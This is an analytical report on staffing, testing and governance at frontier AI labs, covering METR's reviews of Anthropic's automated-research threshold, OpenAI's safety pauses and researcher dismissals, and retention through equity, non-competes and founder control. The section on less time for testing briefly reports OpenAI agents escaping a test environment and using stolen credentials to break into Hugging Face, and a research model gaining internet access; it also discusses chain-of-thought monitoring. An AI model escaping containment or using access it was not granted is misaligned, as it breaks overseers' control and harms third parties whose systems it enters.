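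The tests also go out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI found new kinds of failure in a model that works on long tasks, after giving a limited number of its own staff access. Its usual tests before deployment had missed these failures, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Anthropic has had a similar problem, because its newer models pass nearly all the tests of whether models can do AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models. More safety staff could write harder tests, but they would still need to know what to test for.

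### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of improvement in the company's models. Faster improvement leaves less time to study one model before the next arrives, so a late warning can have serious consequences.

In its first risk report (February 2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge how close its models were to automating research, because the relevant tests had become too easy for the models. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

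In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

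METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced in its share-sale filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

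The August report and the November announcement were 88 days apart. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it made about five and a half months of progress at the earlier rate in that time. This is good evidence that a public safety assessment lagged behind the research, but weaker evidence that Anthropic misled anyone, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about task difficulty. A company with that much uncertainty could reasonably choose a number just below two, but the public version should have included the doubts in the private one.

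Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that removing so much evidence from the November assessment made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had also invited METR in and shown it the private report. Otherwise, nobody outside the company would have known about the difference in wording.

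The reviews do not show that Anthropic's safety team was too small or that turnover weakened it. METR saw figures on headcount and on which staff contributed to progress, but those figures are not public. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR, however, attributed most of the speed-up to AI. If hiring mattered that much, the growth in Anthropic's research staff also increased its safety staff's work.

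Outside evaluators have the same difficulty keeping up. For the assessment, four METR researchers conducted about 15 interviews in a company of thousands and didn't try the unreleased models themselves. Another METR review in October, this one of the August report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

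Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But the access is still voluntary, and critics doubt that an evaluator can be a strong check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, while testers of GPT-4 had had months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month it also said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protections (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised to make any such changes carefully and to keep its safeguards more protective than the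 rival's.

This account, which relies on unnamed sources, describes less time for testing and attributes it to competition. A lab with no turnover can still rush its tests to beat a rival's launch. Growth may add to the pressure, since a larger company has more products waiting for each model, but the account doesn't establish that.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work several times after failures. In July it revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of information for a task. On 18 August it announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In its August statement, OpenAI said it had also moved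 its riskiest work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment projects.

OpenAI also required its staff to respond to warnings faster. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools were to alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams couldn't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they had to pause the run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the safety rules OpenAI was then rewriting dated from 2023. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees at the end of 2023. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would require such a pause.

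The new measures did not prevent another incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Around the same time it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

In November OpenAI described further changes. It now requires **safety cases**, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its strongest models also continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

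These reviews should give staff more time to test at least OpenAI's most capable models, and they give safety staff a set point at which to stop a release. How well the reviews work depends on who can refuse approval and how often they do. OpenAI could make that clearer by publishing how many safety cases its reviewers reject or send back.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers: Tomek Korbak from its safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

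Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Their posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

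For months Korbak had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. He believed these warnings were the real reason OpenAI dismissed him. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee, the three asked the company to keep that ability, to go ahead with its plan to embed outside auditors, and to state clearly how staff may work with such groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

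Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argued that such support means little, because OpenAI would express it whether or not it was sincere. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but gave no details. It may have legal reasons for withholding them, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the misconduct was a serious breach or a pretext.

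The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues less willing to speak, though no fall in the number of objections has been recorded. Shortly before he lost his job, Korbak had publicly written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he could say so. His dismissal could easily make others more careful. Mowshowitz found that people still at OpenAI had not commented, but they may not have known the facts.

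Whatever OpenAI's motives, in one week it lost its main technical contact with METR and two people who worked with outside groups on keeping models' reasoning readable. Whoever took over that work had to learn what OpenAI had told the evaluators and what it had agreed to do.

### Staff who speak up

Many lab employees still object in public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Wang later put the number of signatures at almost 1,400 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of 14,000 to 17,000. Anthropic's 5,300 employees and the 8,000 that OpenAI reportedly planned to have by the end of the year would nearly add up to the lower figure, so the true share may be smaller.

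The letter is only a limited test of employees' willingness to object, because the frontier companies also backed it, according to Axios, and signing it carried little risk. Saying that your own employer is acting irresponsibly takes more courage, and the people who do so are often already leaving. In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*.

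When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. State of AI reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. That suggests senior staff could criticise the company while still working there, though junior employees may feel less secure doing so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who raise concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also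 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The act covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate or act. It doesn't list non-profit evaluators, so it would not by itself protect a conversation with METR. Korbak's warnings to his managers are more likely to be protected, but only if they described a danger or breach that the act covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

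The act also makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. Internal use matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved models that the public couldn't yet use. But a published procedure doesn't protect a researcher whose concern falls short of a catastrophe, such as managers cutting a test from four weeks to one.

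### The case that growth helps safety

Growth also pays for safety work, since a lab with more revenue can hire more safety researchers and give them the computing power that Leike's team lacked. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI increased the computing power it devotes to understanding how its models reason and act. Large labs can also study the most capable models, which few outsiders can access. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty training environments, for example, needed a model the size of Claude Opus and the company's own training data.

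This argument is stronger for research than for checking. If ten people discover a better way to detect deception in models, a lab can use it on every later model, so research depends on the total number of good safety researchers. But someone has to vet each new environment and test each new model, so checking depends more on the number of safety staff relative to the amount of research. A growing lab can therefore produce more useful safety research each year while its checks fall further behind.

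People who leave can also spread what they know. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Leike had already gone there to continue his research. Beth Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding METR, which has since investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, now sits on its board.

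Their careers are good evidence that a departure doesn't have to waste someone's knowledge, and that an outside evaluator can benefit from hiring former insiders. But people who move take their general skills with them more easily than the details of one lab's systems. Barnes couldn't take OpenAI's test records with her, and Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab. A lab that loses a safety researcher still has to replace what that person knew about its own models, even if the field as a whole is no worse off.

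## What have labs done to keep staff and leadership stable, and has it worked?

Labs have mostly tried to keep people by making it expensive for them to leave. Google DeepMind also uses contracts to delay moves to rivals, and several companies have sued over secrets that former employees may have taken. Anthropic also secured its leaders' position by giving its founders a lasting majority in most shareholder votes before it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

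### What a leaver gives up

An employee who resigns loses any shares, or options to buy shares, that have not yet vested. Suppose a grant was worth G when the employee joined, the share price has since changed by a factor of m, and the employee has worked t years of a vesting period of T years. If the shares vest evenly, a leaver gives up

L = m × G × (1 − t/T)

For example, a researcher joins a lab with shares worth $8 million and gets an offer from a rival 18 months later. The loss from accepting it depends heavily on the share price and the vesting period:

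| Share price since joining | Loss with four-year vesting | Loss with two-year vesting |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Unchanged | $5 million | $2 million |
| Tripled | $15 million | $6 million |

If the share price has tripled and vesting takes four years, a rival has to pay $15 million to replace the lost shares before it offers any raise. The rival can also spread the new grant over several years, so that the researcher is just as reluctant to leave again. Meta had an advantage in 2025 because it could pay in cash and publicly traded shares, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still private.

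OpenAI responded to recruiters by speeding up vesting for new employees, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. New employees get their shares sooner, which makes the job more attractive but also cheaper to leave. In one example, halving the vesting period cuts a departing employee's loss from $15 million to $6 million.

OpenAI also paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. If the researcher would lose the bonus by leaving, the largest one would raise the $15 million to $16.5 million. That might sway someone undecided but wouldn't compete with Meta's largest offers. OpenAI hasn't published how many recipients stayed, so outsiders can't tell whether the bonuses worked.

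In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms that year and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Such a threat may be more effective at keeping former employees quiet than at keeping current ones from leaving.

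At Anthropic, the rising share price has probably done more to keep staff than any special bonus. On 30 September 2026, its option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The unvested $46 billion averages almost $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. A rival could afford to replace that amount for a few people, but replacing it for 100 average employees would cost nearly $900 million.

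### Letting staff sell shares

Employees can't spend shares they haven't sold, so private labs have also let them sell some without leaving. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that the price valued the company at $61.5 billion. The two-year rule gave newer employees a reason to stay until the next sale.

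OpenAI held a much larger sale that October for current and former staff who had owned their shares for at least two years. They sold $6.6 billion of the $10.3 billion in shares the company had approved for sale, according to the Hungarian report *A ChatGPT-t fejlesztő OpenAI lett a világ legértékesebb magánvállalata* (hirado.hu, 2025). Experts took the unsold third as a sign of confidence in OpenAI's future. Staff may also have kept shares for tax reasons, or because they had sold in earlier rounds and no longer needed the money.

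Selling shares early could mean missing large gains. Anthropic's valuation when it listed was about 24 times its valuation in the 2025 buyback, though each share had gained less because the company had issued many new ones.

These sales remove one reason for staff to join a company that pays cash, but they also give people enough money to resign, start a company or stop working. No lab has published the departure figures from before and after a sale that would show which effect is larger.

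### Refusing to match an offer

Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's 2025 offers to Anthropic's engineers because he thought this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, Mint reported. He compared Meta's choice of targets to throwing darts at a board. According to TechRepublic, he said being chosen didn't entitle someone to ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague.

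This policy has a financial argument behind it as well as a moral one. Suppose 100 equally skilled researchers each earn $2 million a year and a rival offers five of them $20 million a year. Matching those five offers would add $90 million to the lab's annual costs, while raising all 100 researchers to the same pay would add $1.8 billion. If the lab raises pay only for the five, the other 95 learn that the way to get a rise is to find an outside offer.

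Anthropic's pay was already very unequal for people of similar skill, however, because those who joined early received far cheaper options. Options granted up to the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, against a flotation price of $83. The policy stopped outside offers from setting pay but did not make pay equal. A defender could reasonably justify the difference by saying that early employees took a bigger risk and that everyone knew the terms when they joined.

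Refusing to match Meta's offers didn't cause large numbers of people to leave Anthropic. Mint named two engineers who left for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, and both had previously worked at Meta for years. Keenable lists 12 moves to Meta from OpenAI, which did raise its pay. But OpenAI was larger, and Meta hasn't published how many offers it made to staff at either company, so the comparison doesn't show that refusing to match offers retains staff better than raising pay.

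### Non-competes and paid notice

A **non-compete** is a contract term that stops a former employee from joining a competitor for some time. British courts enforce one only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind has non-competes with some of its British staff and pays them while the ban lasts, which is up to a year for senior people. Google said it used them selectively to protect its legitimate interests. DeepMind's clauses do not appear to have been tested in court.

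A long paid notice period has a similar effect. Employees who resign are still employed until the notice ends, so they can't start work for a rival before then. The company can tell them to stay at home during this period, which in Britain is called garden leave.

Making a researcher wait a year before joining a rival makes them less useful to it, because methods change quickly. Meta, for example, rebuilt its training software and methods in nine months. But the researcher still leaves, and DeepMind pays them for a year in which they do no work. Some researchers may avoid a job with these terms if they can get a similar one without them in California.

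California law voids nearly all non-compete agreements. Since 2024, it has also barred employers from trying to enforce those signed in other states. The main exception covers owners who sell a business, so a company like SpaceX could ask Cursor's founders not to compete after the sale, but not engineers who owned no part of the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered in California, which helps explain how people can resign from one lab and start at another within days.

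DeepMind's high retention rate fits the idea that clauses in its contracts discourage people from leaving. But DeepMind also has many staff in California, where Google can't use such clauses. Comparing departures in London with those in California would be a better test, and Google has the data for this comparison.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

A lab in California can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor, but it can sue if the researcher takes confidential files. The law protects particular secrets, such as unreleased code, but not a person's general skill. Under the federal trade-secrets act, a judge may restrict someone's new job only on evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know.

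xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to get its trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it described what departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file a revised version. That decision concerned what xAI had alleged, so it doesn't settle whether anyone took secrets.

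In its suit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but moving there is legal and the number isn't evidence for the allegation. Scale dropped its similar case against Mercor before a court decided it.

Lawsuits like these probably make people more careful about what they copy before they leave, but there is little sign that they stop people from leaving. Suing can also hurt the company, because it must describe its secret to the court to prove that it had one, and recruits may wonder how it will treat them when they leave.

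### Anthropic's founder share and trust

Anthropic's founders wanted to sell shares to the public without giving up control. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company made up of the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters but no right to profits. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, finds that the first draft of Anthropic's filing had no founder share.

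A majority of the seven founders decides how to use the Class F share, so four people can outvote all other shareholders. If the founders are deadlocked, its votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Including the Class F share, the founders therefore have about 61 percent of the vote.

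Founders lose their place in the group if they die, quit, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mint reports that they can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing before they lose their vote. They can therefore donate 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, without losing control. They could also one day control the company while holding so little stock that they would lose very little money if they made a bad decision.

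The Class F share has no expiry date, but it does have a **sunset rule**, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If fewer than three founders or their successors remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share. The implied departure rate for Anthropic's early hires is 11 percent a year. If each founder had the same chance of leaving and nobody replaced them, the chance of fewer than three remaining would be about 14 percent after five years and 62 percent after ten. All seven have stayed for more than five years, so their true rate is probably lower.

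Anthropic's founders don't choose most of its board. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share and elects four of the seven directors. Its five trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, have no financial stake in the company. The founders and public shareholders elect the other three directors, two of whom are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust began by electing one of five directors and was due to elect three eventually.

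Boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives, so the trust's directors could in principle remove Dario Amodei. But Mowshowitz points out from his reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on some special matters through Class E shares, which depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. The public has little say in any of these decisions. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

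### One founder, seven founders or a charity

Control works differently at Anthropic's competitors. The Meta figure comes from CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*, and the SpaceX figure comes from Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the role of its non-profit foundation.

| Company | Who has the deciding vote | Who could remove the chief executive | Departures among founders and research leaders |
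|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders together (50.1%, plus their own shares) | A board with a majority elected by the trust | None of the seven founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (60.6%) | In practice, only Zuckerberg | LeCun and several expensive recruits |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk (about 85% before listing) | In practice, only Musk | All 11 of Musk's xAI co-founders |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | A board that the foundation appoints | Many, in both research and safety |

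xAI shows most clearly that stable control doesn't produce a stable staff. Nobody could realistically have removed Musk, yet everyone who founded the company with him left within about three years. A single controlling founder may even cause departures, because a researcher who disagrees with the founder's plans has no one else to appeal to. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the loss of that many founders would have started the end of their control.

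Zuckerberg's voting control let Meta spend heavily on a new lab without fear of a shareholder revolt. In 2026 a committee of Meta's board proposed that his extra votes should lapse if he died, left the company or gave up much of his stock. He refused to support any such provision. Meta then announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly so that it could pay employees in stock without weakening his control. Shareholders sued, and Meta has agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial that starts in April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meanwhile, Meta can still pay staff in its existing shares.

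Control is also different from **accountability**, which means that someone can make the leaders explain a decision and can replace them if necessary. Musk's position is very secure, but he is hardly accountable to other shareholders. SpaceX requires them to use arbitration and bars suits by groups that own less than 3 percent of its stock. Anthropic's founders have to persuade one another and work with a board they don't fully choose, so each of them is more constrained, though mostly by insiders.

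OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows that the formal power to remove a leader may not be enough to make the removal last. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff. Of the three directors who had voted to dismiss him and were still on the board, two resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that employees held valuable shares, which gave them a financial reason to want him back, though many also supported him as a leader. OpenAI's foundation still appoints and can replace every director of the operating company, but it would have to consider how many researchers might leave if the board dismissed a leader again.

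The same could happen at Anthropic, although its general counsel said after the OpenAI crisis that it couldn't. Employees now hold a stake worth around $232 billion at the flotation price, and they could lose a lot of money if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. The trust has not yet had to make such a decision against the wishes of both founders and staff, so there is no evidence of who would win.

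### Does a shared mission explain Anthropic's low turnover?

Amodei credits Anthropic's retention to belief in its mission of developing AI safely, and said that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought". Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, told Mint that job candidates named Anthropic more often than any other company as their first choice of employer. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way.

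The mission probably mattered a lot to the earliest employees. People who joined in 2021 or 2022 chose a small company with hardly any revenue, and they couldn't have known how much its shares would be worth. Many could have earned more elsewhere at the time. This is good evidence about why they joined, but weaker evidence about why they stayed once the shares had risen.

Andrew Benson of Hill.com thinks the shares kept people at Anthropic. He told CNN that it had been clear for some time that the company was "a rocket" and that people didn't leave because they knew what it would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian report. Benson runs a marketplace for such shares, which may incline him to see financial motives. Still, the size of the gains supports his view. At the flotation price, 100,000 options at 52 cents had a paper gain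 of more than $8 million.

Anthropic's fast growth also makes its turnover look low. Many of its employees have been there for less than a year, so they have had little time to become dissatisfied and probably have few vested shares to take with them. Its recent success is another explanation, since engineers liked Claude's coding ability and researchers tend to want to work on the best model. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its hires as Anthropic did, without offering stock that could grow at a start-up's pace, which is a reason not to give Anthropic's mission too much credit. However, DeepMind also had a strong sense of purpose, and some of its staff had non-competes.

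Amodei reportedly worries about people joining Anthropic for the money, so he seems to doubt that the mission still attracts every applicant. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* mentions an unverified post by one candidate who would have been unhappy with that outcome. The question may put off people who care only about money, but candidates can guess which answer Anthropic wants.

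Employees' charitable pledges are more reliable evidence of why they joined. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic will add three shares for each one they give, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic will add one share for each. If most newer employees pledged the full amount, it would suggest that money wasn't their main reason for joining, but it wouldn't show that they agreed with Anthropic about AI, since they could support other causes.

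A mission can also make people leave, as Jacob Coxon's resignation shows. The more a lab recruits people with strong principles, the more of them it may lose if it appears to break its promises.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the public figures don't separate them. On present evidence, the mission helps explain who joined Anthropic early and why some turned down Meta, but the share price explains the low turnover since then at least as well as the mission does.

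### What share sales could reveal

Anthropic's employees can now start selling their shares. Most investors who held shares before a listing must wait up to 180 days to sell, and Anthropic's founders must wait up to a year to sell most of theirs, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its first results as a listed company, probably in early 2027.

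After that, most will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making such a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. This is meant to prevent insider trading. It may also stop people from selling in a panic, but it doesn't keep them from resigning.

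It isn't known how many employees sold shares on the first day, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on CNN. Directors and top executives have to report their trades, but ordinary researchers don't. Each founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth about $280 million but only 1.4 percent of a typical founder's holding. In any case, a sale is weak evidence about loyalty, because someone whose wealth is nearly all in one company has good reason to sell some of it, even if they intend to work there for another decade.

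Anthropic's annual reports should give a better measure of staff turnover than estimates based on career profiles. Listed US companies publish how many unvested shares employees forfeited during the year, mostly by leaving. If staff held 400 million unvested shares at the start of a year and forfeited 20 million, people with roughly 5 percent of the unvested stock left that year. This measure gives more weight to employees with large grants.

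Changes in the share price will also help separate the motives. If the price fell by half and few people left, Amodei's explanation would look much stronger. If departures rose soon after the large sale in early 2027, that would suggest many had been waiting for the money. Where they went would still matter, because an employee who leaves to fund AI safety research forfeits unvested shares just like one who leaves for a better offer from Meta.
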